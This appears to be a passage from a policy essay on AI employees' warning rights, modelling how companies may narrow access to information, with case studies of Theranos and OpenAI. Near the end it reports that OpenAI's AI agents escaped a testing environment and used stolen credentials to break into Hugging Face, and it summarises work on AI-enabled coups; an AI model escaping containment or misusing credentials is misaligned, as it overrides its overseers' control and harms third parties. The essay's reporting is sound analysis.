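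The next table compares three kinds of work at $L=100$. In each, the company starts with 112 informed people and a 10.6% chance of a warning, and then $p$ doubles to 0.002.

| Value of informing $n$ people | Cost of halving from 112 to 56, then to 28 | People informed after the law | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant minus $1118/n$ | 10, then 20 | 81 | 15.0% |
| $10\ln n$ | 6.9, then 6.9 | 56 | 10.6% |
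| $1.89\sqrt{n}$ | 5.9, then 4.1 | 25 | 4.8% |

The first row could describe a project that needs one specialist of each of several kinds. The company can easily stop informing spare employees, but it soon reaches people it can't replace, and about half of the gain in warnings remains. The last row is closer to work made up of many small separate contributions, where each cut in the number of informed employees makes the next cut less harmful to the work. In that case, the law more than halves the chance of a warning.

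There is some evidence about how restricting information harms a company, but not about the shape of the curve. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) reports interviews at HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard. The interviewers had expected staff to complain that restrictions led to worse decisions or hindered creativity, but staff talked more often about security procedures delaying new products. Such delays would especially hurt a company racing its competitors, which is a reason to expect a high $b$ and wide access. The HP researchers also worried more about protecting clients' information than about technical secrets, since they did not generally expect other leading technology firms to spy on them. An AI company that does expect spying would have more reason to restrict access to its technical secrets.

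Rønde (2001), in *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing*, modelled a firm that may lose its secrets when competitors hire its employees. In the model, sharing a secret with fewer employees can be profitable even though production suffers. It is most profitable when production suffers little and competition is neither very tough nor very weak. Rønde also found that giving employees different pieces of information is more profitable than giving some employees more than others.

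Rønde studies employees who take secrets to a rival, not employees who report dangers, but the result also matters for warnings. Suppose one group at an AI company knows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and another knows that the company plans to release it next week without new safeguards. Each group may have hundreds of members, yet nobody in either knows enough to recognize that the release is dangerous. The company could therefore share information with many employees and still have almost none who know enough to give a warning.

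Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, studied a similar trade-off in criminal organizations. Sharing information widely makes such an organization more efficient, partly because it strengthens trust among members who can't rely on the courts, but it also exposes more of the organization to the police. They found that the best information structure is a hierarchy under some conditions and separate cells under others. They also asked how the police should direct their efforts, given that the organization will reorganize in response.

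That last step applies well to warning rights, because a legislature that treats a company's present access rules as fixed will overestimate what a new right can do. Other parts of the crime model apply poorly. Its threat is law enforcement from outside, and it has no equivalent of the employee who decides to report. An AI company can also enforce contracts in court, so it doesn't need shared secrets to hold its staff together, although Achiam's account of OpenAI suggests that open access there did depend on a kind of trust.

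### Hiding a danger or fixing it

The company could also reduce the expected cost of a warning by removing the danger. Suppose that this costs $F$ and that the company can then let everyone know, because a report would no longer harm it.

At $L=100$ and $p=0.001$, the company prefers fixing the danger to hiding it if $F$ is below 32.5. If the law doubles $p$, the limit rises to 39.4, so a company facing a repair bill of 35 would hide the danger before the law and fix it afterwards. The number of warnings would fall to zero, and the public would be safer. Even where the offset is complete for dangers that stay hidden, a warning right can do some good by making secrecy more expensive.

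However, the company can avoid much of this pressure by hiding the danger, which roughly halves what it is willing to spend on a fix. If it had to keep all 1,000 people informed, it would pay up to 63.2 to fix the danger before the law and 86.5 after it.

Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng came closest to modelling the general claim about warning rights. The McCombs School of Business summarizes their work in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. In their model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can either fix it or report it outside the company. When rewards for whistleblowers are moderate, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect. When rewards are very large, the worker is more likely to report it, so the manager says nothing. Reports then become less frequent because the worker doesn't know about the defect, and the defect stays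 unfixed.

This result is harsher than the one in the model with $n$ and $L$, where the company can fix a danger without telling the people who might report it. Which version fits an AI company depends on who fixes the dangers. The people who tested a model's safeguards are often the best able to fix a flaw in them, and they are also well placed to describe the flaw to the attorney general.

Zheng gives the example of the blood-testing startup Theranos, whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about the company's faulty devices. Employees had trouble piecing together how bad the problems were. The case illustrates the damage secrecy can do, but it is not evidence that rewards for whistleblowers caused the secrecy, and Zheng says the study is purely theoretical.

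Nan and Zheng get the harmful result only when the reward is large. The SEC's whistleblower program awarded nearly $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year. California's AI law and the federal bill compensate employees for retaliation but pay nothing for a report, so they may well fall in the moderate range, where companies keep sharing information. Nobody knows where that range ends for an AI company. An employee with valuable equity and strong views about catastrophe may respond to protection in ways that a model of cash rewards doesn't capture.

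A manager can mislead staff instead of keeping quiet. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a manager who can divert company money for private benefit and whose pay depends on the share price. He tells an employee how a project is going and can exaggerate, though doing so harms him somewhat. The employee does her job best when she knows the truth. She can also send investors a rough version of what he told her, and a whistleblower reward makes her put more effort into that.

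Stronger rewards help investors learn more, which discourages the manager from diverting money. But investors also give more weight to what the employee passes on, so the manager has a stronger reason to give her a rosy account, and her work suffers. The company as a whole can lose if rewards are already large and its success depends heavily on employees being well informed. Banerjee and colleagues found that better mandatory public disclosure avoids this problem, because investors rely on it and give the employee's information less weight. Their model measures the company's value but not harm to outsiders, so a policy that lowers value in the model could still be worth having for public safety.

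Top managers may also try to buy silence. In *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (2012), a division manager is more likely to hold damaging evidence when his division performs badly, and top management may bribe him to keep quiet. The bribe rewards him for poor results, so he works less hard. An AI company could use such payments to prevent warnings without restricting access to information. OpenAI's old threat to take back the equity of departing critics had a similar purpose, but used a penalty instead of a payment. If warning rights make such deals unenforceable, a company that relied on the deals could restrict access instead.

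All these models describe managers who would rather outsiders did not know about a problem. But many problems are cheap to fix early, and a manager who hears of them in time can fix them before outsiders need to know. IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* lists the losses a company avoids by doing so, including fines, a fall in its share price and shareholder lawsuits. In the access model, such a company has a low $F$ for most dangers and wants many people looking for them. That changes when the fix is to delay a major release by months, or when nobody knows how to fix the problem.

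### Why an honest company might restrict access

A warning can harm even a company with nothing to hide, because employees make mistakes. The same formula applies if $p$ is the chance that an informed person reports a danger that doesn't exist and $L$ is the company's loss from the false alarm.

Kuang, Lee and Qin (2021), in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that firms paid significantly higher audit fees after outside allegations, whether or not the allegations had substance. But auditors were more likely to give an adverse opinion on a firm's internal controls when an allegation was substantiated. A false alarm therefore probably has a smaller $L$ than a true one. If $L$ for a false alarm is below $2.7b$, the cost of false alarms gives the honest company no reason to restrict access.

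Restricting access could even make false alarms more common. An engineer who sees one alarming test result, but not the follow-up test in which the safeguard worked, has more reason to file a mistaken report than one who saw both. The access model leaves out this effect because it treats $p$ as fixed. An honest company that expects mistaken reports may do better to explain its results more fully than to restrict access.

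A company might also change what it finds out in the first place. Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* models a manager who wants to maximize the company's value and must choose an early-warning system before knowing whether a product has a defect. Without whistleblowing, the best choice is a perfectly informative system, since the employee who sees its warnings can find and fix defects. When whistleblowing is a real possibility, the manager may prefer a less accurate system.

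With a large enough reward for whistleblowers, the best system is biased toward pessimism if a defect seemed unlikely beforehand and toward optimism if it seemed likely. Nan distinguishes substantiated reports, which raise the company's value and encourage the employee to work harder, from meritless ones, which can shut down the business needlessly and discourage effort.

For AI companies, the optimistic bias is the more worrying result. A company that already suspects its model is dangerous could run fewer tests, or choose tests the model is likely to pass. An investigator would then have no access list to examine, and senior managers would be as ignorant as everyone else. In that respect, limiting the tests is worse than compartmentalization, where at least some people know about the danger and can work on it.

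Trade secrets give an honest company another reason to restrict access, unrelated to warning rights. Each informed person might take the technology to a competitor or give it to a foreign government. Suppose that, at $L=100$, each person with access adds 0.2 to the company's expected losses from theft and leaks. Even if nobody gave a warning, the company would inform only 50 of its 1,000 employees. With $p=0.001$, it informs about 34. If a law then doubles $p$, the company informs only about 26.

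Fear of theft explains almost all of the secrecy at this company. The company cut the list from 1,000 names to 34 for that reason and removed another eight because of warning rights, so an outsider who blamed warning rights for the whole reduction would be badly wrong. The company's response also offsets less of the law's effect here. The law raises the chance of a warning from 3.3% to 5.0%. Without that response, the chance would have reached 6.5%, so about half of the gain survives. The company has already cut the group so far for other reasons that the risk of a warning plays a smaller part in its decision.

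### When the employee already knows

In much of the formal work on whistleblowing, an employee already has the information and decides whether to disclose it. Michael Ting, in *Whistleblowing* (2008), modelled an employee whose effort determines how good a project is, a manager who decides whether to approve it, and a politician who can overrule the manager. The employee and the politician want only good projects to go ahead. The employee blows the whistle by telling the politician how good the project is.

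Ting found that the value of protecting the employee depends on what the manager wants. If he tends to reject projects, protection is clearly good because it stops him from suppressing her effort. If he tends to approve them, protection may do more harm by reducing her effort than good by informing the politician, and the best policy may even be to ban whistleblowing. One plausible reason for the reduced effort is that an employee who can count on the politician to stop a bad project has less need to improve it.

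The manager eager to approve looks a lot like an AI company eager to launch, so Ting's pessimistic case seems the relevant one. But his result concerns lost effort, and it arises even though the employee always knows how good the project is. This loss of effort would be a drawback of warning rights separate from any caused by restricting access. It also matters less when the danger is a catastrophe, since a politician would accept a good deal of lost effort in exchange for learning about it.

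In the working paper *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (which later appeared as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*), Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) asked how an authority should act on reports when the accused can retaliate. An agent, such as a company manager, decides whether to do something wrong. A monitor, such as an employee, sees what he does and sends the authority an accusation or an all-clear, with no proof either way. The authority commits in advance to how often it will intervene after each kind of message. The agent then threatens to punish the monitor if the authority intervenes.

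If the authority intervenes only after accusations, the agent can tell from any intervention that the monitor accused him. He can then silence her with a severe enough threat, which he never has to carry out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that the authority must therefore sometimes intervene after an all-clear, and may do best to ignore some accusations. With their illustrative payoffs, their formula has the authority intervene after 50% of accusations and about 5% of all-clears. A guilty agent would then have to punish the monitor fairly often for interventions she did not cause. Punishing her also harms him, so the threat is no longer worth making, and he behaves honestly.

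They add a British example, which they call only suggestive. Until 2004 the regulator that reviewed company accounts investigated only when it received a credible complaint, and it got about four complaints a year. It then began to investigate some companies without waiting for a complaint, and the number of complaints rose to an average of 50 a year.

They also show that an authority can't use the number of complaints under a single policy to judge how much wrongdoing there is. Any complaint rate is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing, because silence may mean monitors are afraid. They propose increasing both rates of intervention in the same proportion and seeing how complaints change. In their model, the threats work just as well as before, so a fall in complaints must come from agents who have stopped misbehaving.

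This inference fails if the agent can control what the monitor sees. More intervention would then give him a reason to hide his conduct from her, and complaints would fall while the wrongdoing continued. An AI regulator that used the method could conclude that a company's conduct had improved when the company had only restricted what its employees could see.

Their advice to intervene without an accusation could still reduce the gain from secrecy, for a reason unrelated to retaliation. Suppose the authority's own inspections would discover the danger 75% of the time at the company with $L=100$, and that such a discovery would cost the company as much as a warning. A warning then makes a difference only in the other 25% of cases, so its expected cost falls from 100 to 25. That is below $2.7b$, so the company informs all 1,000 employees. The chance that the authority learns of the danger, from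 inspectors or employees, rises from 10.6% to about 91%, even at the original $p=0.001$.

Inspections would have to be very good to have this effect. If they found the danger only half the time, a warning would still carry an expected cost of 50, and the company would keep the fact to about 259 people. Inspectors who depended on the company's staff to show them where to look would also find it less often as the company told fewer people. For models used only inside a company, regulators are far from a 75% chance of discovery, because they can't yet reliably establish which systems exist.

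## How narrower access weakens warnings

When a company limits a fact to 20 people, fewer employees can warn about it. This reduces sensor value, the chance that a credible warning reaches an authority in time, by the same amount whether the company was worried about spies or whistleblowers.

Restricting access to information can weaken warnings in five ways. Fewer people can warn, and fewer can confirm what the first person reported. The company can more easily guess who sent an anonymous report. The evidence may end up in pieces that nobody can put together. And if the company vets people before telling them anything, it may choose those least willing to warn.

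### From 200 people to 20

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 employees know of a danger and that each independently gives a warning with probability 0.01. The chance of at least one warning is $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. If only 20 employees know, the chance falls to 18%. Each of the 20 would have to be almost ten times as likely to warn to bring it back to 87%.

The chance of a second warning falls much further. With $n$ informed people and a probability $p$ for each,

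$$P(\text{at least two})=1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1},$$

which is 60% for 200 people and 1.7% for 20. When $np$ is small, the expression is close to $(np)^2/2$, so a group that is already small loses three quarters of its chance of a second warning each time the company halves it.

When an authority receives only one report, it has one employee's word against the company's. The company can reply that she misread the data or has a grudge. That reply is much harder to defend when a colleague from another team, who saw a different test, independently reports the same problem.

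Employees' decisions to warn are not really independent, though, because employees share managers, friends, equity and often a belief in the project. Suppose there is a four-in-five chance that loyalty keeps the whole group silent, and that otherwise each member warns with probability 0.05. The average probability for each person is still 0.01, but the results are quite different.

| | 200 informed people | 20 informed people |
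|---|---|---|
| Independent: at least one warning | 87% | 18% |
| Independent: at least two | 60% | 1.7% |
| Shared loyalty: at least one warning | 20% | 13% |
| Shared loyalty: at least two | 20% | 5.3% |

If the same loyalty keeps everyone quiet, a large group is hardly more likely to produce a warning than a small one, so restricting access prevents few warnings. Warnings also tend to come from several people at once, because whatever breaks the loyalty of one breaks it for others too. The eleven people from OpenAI who signed the Right to Warn letter are an example.

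Two hundred people spread over a dozen teams are less likely to share a single loyalty than 20 who work side by side every day. Replacing a large, mixed group with one close team could therefore cut the chance of a warning from about 87% to about 13%, a bigger drop than a calculation that assumes people decide independently would give.

### Finding the source

An anonymous report is easier to trace when fewer people have seen the information in it. If 200 people have read a test result, and a report about it mentions a meeting that a quarter of them attended, 50 people could have written the report. If only 20 people have read the result, the same detail leaves five, and a manager can question five people in an afternoon.

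An employee who realizes this can protect herself by leaving out details, which makes her report less convincing, or by saying nothing. If the fear of being identified halves each person's probability of warning to 0.005, the chance of at least one warning from the 20 falls from 18% to 9.5%, and the chance of two falls to 0.4%. Counting the informed people would miss this loss, because the 20 who remain would be less willing to speak than before.

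### Pieces of the evidence

Some dangers are visible only to a person who knows several facts at once. Suppose there are three: a model gives effective help with a biological weapon, its safeguards are easy to bypass, and managers intend to release it anyway. If each of 200 employees has a 50% chance of knowing each fact, independently of the others, about 25 of them know all three. If the company halves everyone's access, so that each chance drops to 25%, only about three do. If each fully informed employee has a 1% chance of giving a warning, the chance of at least one such warning falls from 22% to 3%.

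The average employee in this example has lost half of what they knew, but the number who can see the whole danger has fallen by seven eighths. Employees could undo much of this by talking to each other, so a rule against discussing a project with colleagues outside it can weaken warnings as much as restricting access to the documents.

### Who passes the vetting

The calculations so far assume that everyone is equally likely to warn. Suppose instead that 20 of the 200 employees are outspoken, each with a 0.055 probability of warning, and the other 180 are quiet, each with a probability of 0.005. The chance of at least one warning from all 200 is still 87%. A group of 20 outspoken people gives 68%, and a group of 20 quiet ones gives 9.5%, so the choice of members can matter more than the number.

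Security vetting could push that choice toward people less likely to speak up. A vetter who wants to keep secrets from a rival or a foreign government looks for discretion and loyalty, and may count a history of public disputes with employers against a candidate. Those traits and that history plausibly also indicate how readily someone would call the attorney general. This link is a guess, though. A vetter might equally favour people who take rules seriously, who may be quicker than others to report a violation.

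### When a small group is enough

A smaller group may send more reliable warnings. Suppose that when there is no danger, each member of a mixed group of 200 has a 0.5% chance of sending a mistaken warning, while each of 20 experts has a 0.1% chance. The mixed group then raises a false alarm 63% of the time and the experts 2%. If one suspected danger in ten is real, an authority warned by the experts will find a real danger about half the time, compared with 13% of the time when warned by the mixed group. An agency with few investigators might well prefer to hear from the experts.

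However, the experts stay silent about 82% of the real dangers. The mixed group may also include the same 20 experts. If it does, an authority that knows each reporter's job can give the experts' reports more weight and still hear from everyone else. This requires reporters to reveal their jobs, which is risky for the reasons above.

The calculations also leave out how much one person can achieve. One well-placed employee may be enough, because an authority with the power to inspect only needs to learn from her where to look. Theranos, for example, deliberately divided its staff, and warnings still got out.

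### What Theranos staff could see

Theranos started selling blood tests to the public in late 2013. Elizabeth Holmes and Sunny Balwani, its president, led investors to believe that the company's own devices ran all of them. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld their fraud convictions, the Edison was the only Theranos device used on patients' samples, and it ran only twelve kinds of test. Other tests ran on outside manufacturers' machines, some of which Theranos had modified.

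Erika Cheung tested patients' samples in Theranos's clinical laboratory and sent reports to Tyler Shultz, who worked on the team that validated the tests. Then Balwani barred staff from talking to anyone outside their own department. As Cheung recounted in BioSpace's *Theranos’ Epic Self-Destruction Offers Lessons for Biotech Companies*, the company later moved the laboratory to a separate building, and clinical staff had to review data in an office until managers trusted them near the Theranos machines. People also left so quickly that few understood what was happening. She believed that the company did all this on purpose, and that it left employees unable even to ask the right questions.

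The separation probably hid a lot from someone in her position. Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $149 million over the two years, while investors heard about large sums from the military. Holmes personally put drug companies' logos on reports that praised the device. Visiting investors gave blood and watched a Theranos machine appear to test it, but the machine was running a "null protocol" and staff secretly tested some of the samples on other manufacturers' equipment.

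Employees in Theranos's laboratory saw its failures despite the siloing. Cheung saw quality-control checks fail, often twice a day. She testified that staff would delete up to two of six data points to get the result they wanted, BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial* reported, and she kept spreadsheets of the problems she found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Theranos whistle blower tells of being star struck by Holmes*. Shultz saw a syphilis test get 65% of known samples right in one run and 80% in the next, before the validation report claimed 95%. The siloing kept employees from learning the extent of the fraud, but Shultz later told NPR that it was an "open secret" inside Theranos that the technology didn't exist, according to Dark Daily.

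Theranos employees could sometimes use what they knew about the company's blood-testing devices to see through claims about things they had never witnessed. Tyler Shultz's grandfather George, a former US Secretary of State who sat on the board, told him that the devices were in use on medical evacuation helicopters. Tyler knew this couldn't be true because the devices barely worked inside the company's own building. At Elizabeth Holmes's trial, General James Mattis testified that the military had never installed one on such an aircraft.

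### How the warnings got out

The first warning to an authority concerned one narrow practice. Laboratories must periodically test samples from an outside organization to prove that their results are accurate, and they must handle these samples just as they handle patients' blood. In early 2014, Theranos staff ran some of the samples on both the Edison and other manufacturers' machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees said that Balwani then ordered them to report only the results from the other machines, although the company was using the Edison for patients. *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015), the Wall Street Journal article that exposed the company, says that an employee calling himself Colin Ramirez reported this to New York state's public-health laboratory in March. An official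 there replied that it sounded like a form of cheating. The employee was evidently Shultz, who Dark Daily says contacted the New York regulators under an alias.

He could make that complaint without knowing about the company's finances or its staged demonstrations. Partial evidence was enough because the rule was specific, so an official could recognize a violation from a single practice. An AI employee with one alarming test result and no equivalent rule to compare it with would have a harder time.

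In April 2014, New York forwarded the complaint to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal regulator of clinical laboratories. Cheung also reported the laboratory's problems to federal regulators. CMS made an unannounced inspection late in 2015, and Fortune (2016) reported that CMS had concluded the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety". In its letter to the company, CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so complaints were at least part of the reason for it. But the inspection came about 19 months after New York forwarded the first complaint, and Theranos had been testing patients throughout. Nobody knows whether a fuller complaint would have brought the inspectors sooner.

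Carreyrou's article, published in October 2015 shortly before the inspection ended, drew on four former employees and internal emails. That corroboration made it difficult for Theranos to dismiss the story as one person's misunderstanding, as executives had done when Cheung raised the quality-control failures and they told her she was unqualified to judge. The witnesses' knowledge didn't have to be perfect. One told Carreyrou that the Edison handled 15 kinds of test in December 2014, while the appeals court's figure was 12, but the difference hardly mattered when Theranos offered more than 240 tests.

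Having several witnesses also protected Holmes's convictions. She argued on appeal that former laboratory directors had given improper expert opinions. The judges agreed in part but, CBS News reported, found the error harmless because other employees had also established that the technology failed. If the company had limited that knowledge to the directors, her objection would have been a far greater threat to the convictions.

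Theranos also made things difficult for the few employees who warned about problems. Shultz resigned the day after he emailed Holmes about the problems, and received a scornful reply from Balwani. After Cheung left, the company's lawyer had a man wait all day outside her new workplace to hand her a letter, according to MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*. Shultz said that the company punished people who spoke up, and so was left with people willing to do as they were told. Theranos could therefore end up with employees who were less likely to object, even without formal vetting.

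Theranos is limited evidence about AI companies for two reasons. First, people know about it because the warnings got out, and a company whose siloing worked perfectly would not be a famous case. Second, thousands of outsiders unintentionally checked Theranos's work. About a dozen doctors and nurses complained about results, and when one doctor had a worrying potassium test repeated elsewhere, it came back normal. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only inside a company produces no such signals. Warnings would then depend more on what employees know.

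### Dangerous knowledge held by a few

In 2025, several writers argued that it is dangerous if only a few people at an AI company know what its most advanced systems can do, whether or not any of them would warn an authority.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, made the argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects companies to keep the first such system secret for some months by default. Only a few teams in an internal silo, plus leadership and security staff, would know its capabilities. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns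 to take seriously.

Kokotajlo mainly worries that this group may sincerely but wrongly conclude that a system is safe, with too few people looking at the evidence to correct the mistake. Sensor value doesn't capture this loss because it counts only dangers that someone inside the company already recognizes. With fewer people looking, the company will recognize fewer of them.

He also expects warnings to do badly under such secrecy. If company leaders have brought the president into the project, he thinks the president will at first see a whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help discredit the person. He suggests that a security team could use the new system to work out which employees might be leaking. Leakers in a small group are already easier to identify, and this would make the problem much worse. His remedy includes a public safety case, a document explaining why the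 company believes its systems are not endangering people. Employees could criticize it publicly without asking permission.

In the same year, the research group Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do the work of these helpers. One risk they identify is that a few people, such as a company's leaders, gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. If these leaders needed fewer people, there would also be fewer potential witnesses.

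In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe how a company might give access to an internal AI system to all its staff, to selected teams, or to only a handful of people such as executives and the board. They think restricting access to selected teams could reduce misuse but may also limit oversight of what those teams do with the system. In the narrowest case, a few people hold nearly all the information about the company's most advanced work, and with strong nondisclosure agreements there is little or no meaningful oversight. They find it conceivable that a company would go this far to prevent leaks that could help its competitors, so this could happen even if employees had no warning rights.

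Even so, they recommend need-to-know access that narrows as systems become more capable. Security-cleared staff, such as security researchers, would have full access, while product and sales staff would have little or none. Their reason is that anyone who can use a powerful system can also misuse it. But people can learn what a system can do without using it, so a company could let 20 people run a model while 200 read its test results.

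Stix and colleagues point out that even employees who use an internal system may not know its dangerous capabilities. They want the company to give those employees a system card, a document describing what the system can do and what safety work the company has done on it. They do not name employees without access as readers of the card. Selected government agencies would also get it, so an authority could learn of a danger without waiting for an employee to report it. But if the card left something out, the small group of employees with access would still be best able to notice.

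## Why AI companies have restricted access so far

Most public evidence about restricted access at AI companies concerns OpenAI, which has tightened its rules several times since 2024. Warning rights can explain a change only if managers expected protected reports and wanted to prevent them. To judge whether they did, it helps to know what happened shortly before each change, whether an employee had made a protected disclosure, and whether the company hid safety results or only technical secrets a rival would want.

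### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company accused him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking, though it was unclear what either man had leaked.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security, warning that the Chinese Communist Party might steal "key algorithmic secrets", as Futurism recounted. In remarks that NDTV quoted, he said he also shared the memo with the board, which made OpenAI's leaders very unhappy. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, human resources then gave him a formal warning, and the company later questioned him about his team's loyalty.

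The alleged leak was a different document, which Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment, and the company found it when it searched his computer. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which it considered confidential. Aschenbrenner denies that the document was sensitive, and says OpenAI told him the separate security memo was a major reason for firing him.

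Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side of the story. OpenAI later told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure. Company politics may also have contributed. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign an employee letter demanding that the board resign, and he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023.

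If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI punished him for an internal warning about weak security. The warning probably wasn't legally protected, because California law at the time covered only reports of legal violations, and weak security doesn't necessarily break the law. Senator Grassley's federal bill, which covers security lapses, might well protect a memo to the board but not a document sent to three outside researchers.

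OpenAI lost an informed employee when it fired Aschenbrenner, and his colleagues may have become more careful, but none of the accounts describes a cut in what they could see. Aschenbrenner was also asking the company to guard its secrets better. If OpenAI had taken his advice, it would have restricted access because of his warning, but not to prevent further warnings. A researcher who looked only at the order of events could mistake that for evidence that warnings lead companies to hide information.

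### Information tenting

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security and was developing projects under what it called tenting, which let only approved team members see the work. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), this kept each team's code, data and even conversations separate. The main example was o1, a model developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, its developers could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

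OpenAI also vetted its staff more strictly, required fingerprint scans to enter sensitive labs, and kept internal systems off the internet unless somebody approved a connection. It hired a new head of information security from the data company Palantir and put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, on its board.

The people who described these changes to the newspaper gave espionage as the reason. According to OODA Loop's summary of their account, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. One person close to the security team said the episode had made OpenAI "much more rigorous". OpenAI said it was investing in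 security generally and was not responding to any specific incident.

Tenting makes much more sense as a defence against an employee who might take a new method to a competitor or a foreign government than as a response to DeepSeek's alleged copying. Anyone who can use a public chatbot can collect its answers, so a company can't stop distillation by hiding a project from its own engineers. OpenAI was also already tenting o1 during its development in 2024, before DeepSeek released its model. That year, US officials warned technology start-ups that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their data. DeepSeek's success may have made managers take that threat more seriously.

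None of these accounts mentions a protected disclosure or a rule aimed at safety results. But a tent around a project hides nearly everything about it, so a company can restrict safety results without deciding to. Suppose a model in a tent fails a test of whether it will help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer outside the tent won't learn how the model works or that it failed, even though the company could describe the failure without giving a rival anything useful.

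The other measures affect warnings less directly. A fingerprint scanner doesn't change what people inside the lab know, but its records could help the company find out who saw a document. An offline system makes it harder both to steal model weights and to send a test report to the attorney general. The reports describe vetting as a defence against spies and don't say whether OpenAI counts a history of public criticism against an applicant.

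Some staff disliked the new system because it slowed their work. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one told the Financial Times, adding that OpenAI had since begun to tell more people about the particular things they needed. That must have made collaboration easier, but it may not have helped employees warn about dangers. Someone who learns only what a task requires may see just part of a danger that an employee with full access could recognize. OpenAI could have doubled the number of people with some access to a project without adding anyone who knew enough to report a danger.

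### Staff who wanted tighter access

OpenAI was much more open internally than the stories about tents suggest. Reuters interviewed five people familiar with its practices for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). Employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including to top leaders and the board. Some thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

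One of their complaints was that too many people had access to too much internal information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the company's research documentation was on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Slack, a messaging service. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not contain model weights or critical details of its models.

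These employees were warning about a danger and wanted the company to restrict access. They warned managers and the board, and the law probably did not protect them for most of this period, for the same reason as in Aschenbrenner's case. One source and OpenAI told Reuters that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, but AsiaOne gives no date for the change and doesn't say whether it covers safety results.

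The slow response is some evidence that OpenAI's managers were not eager to reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. The employees' complaints gave them a good excuse to close off much of the company's research, since they could have said that safety-minded staff had asked for it, but they apparently left a lot of it open for years. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, thought that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. In the access model, a company that benefits greatly from wide access, as OpenAI did, restricts information only if a warning or a theft would harm it severely.

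This inference is limited because access to code doesn't imply access to test results. A company could let a thousand engineers read its code but share the results of testing a model for dangerous abilities with only 20 people.

By late 2026 espionage had become a concrete reason to restrict access. On October 13 the US Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and he had used an AI tool meant for employees to look up documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can access.

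A large, messy repository used to be hard to search, and the complexity of OpenAI's may have deterred some attackers. AI agents can now search that much material. An employee looking for evidence of a hidden danger could also use the AI tool, so restricting what staff may ask it could limit warnings as well as spying.

OpenAI had begun a larger security effort before the arrest. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

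### Three researchers lose their jobs

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the company's most serious accident up to then. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, spend six days examining what had happened. Korbak was METR's technical contact.

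OpenAI first said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. At least some of this information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). A week later, the company said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

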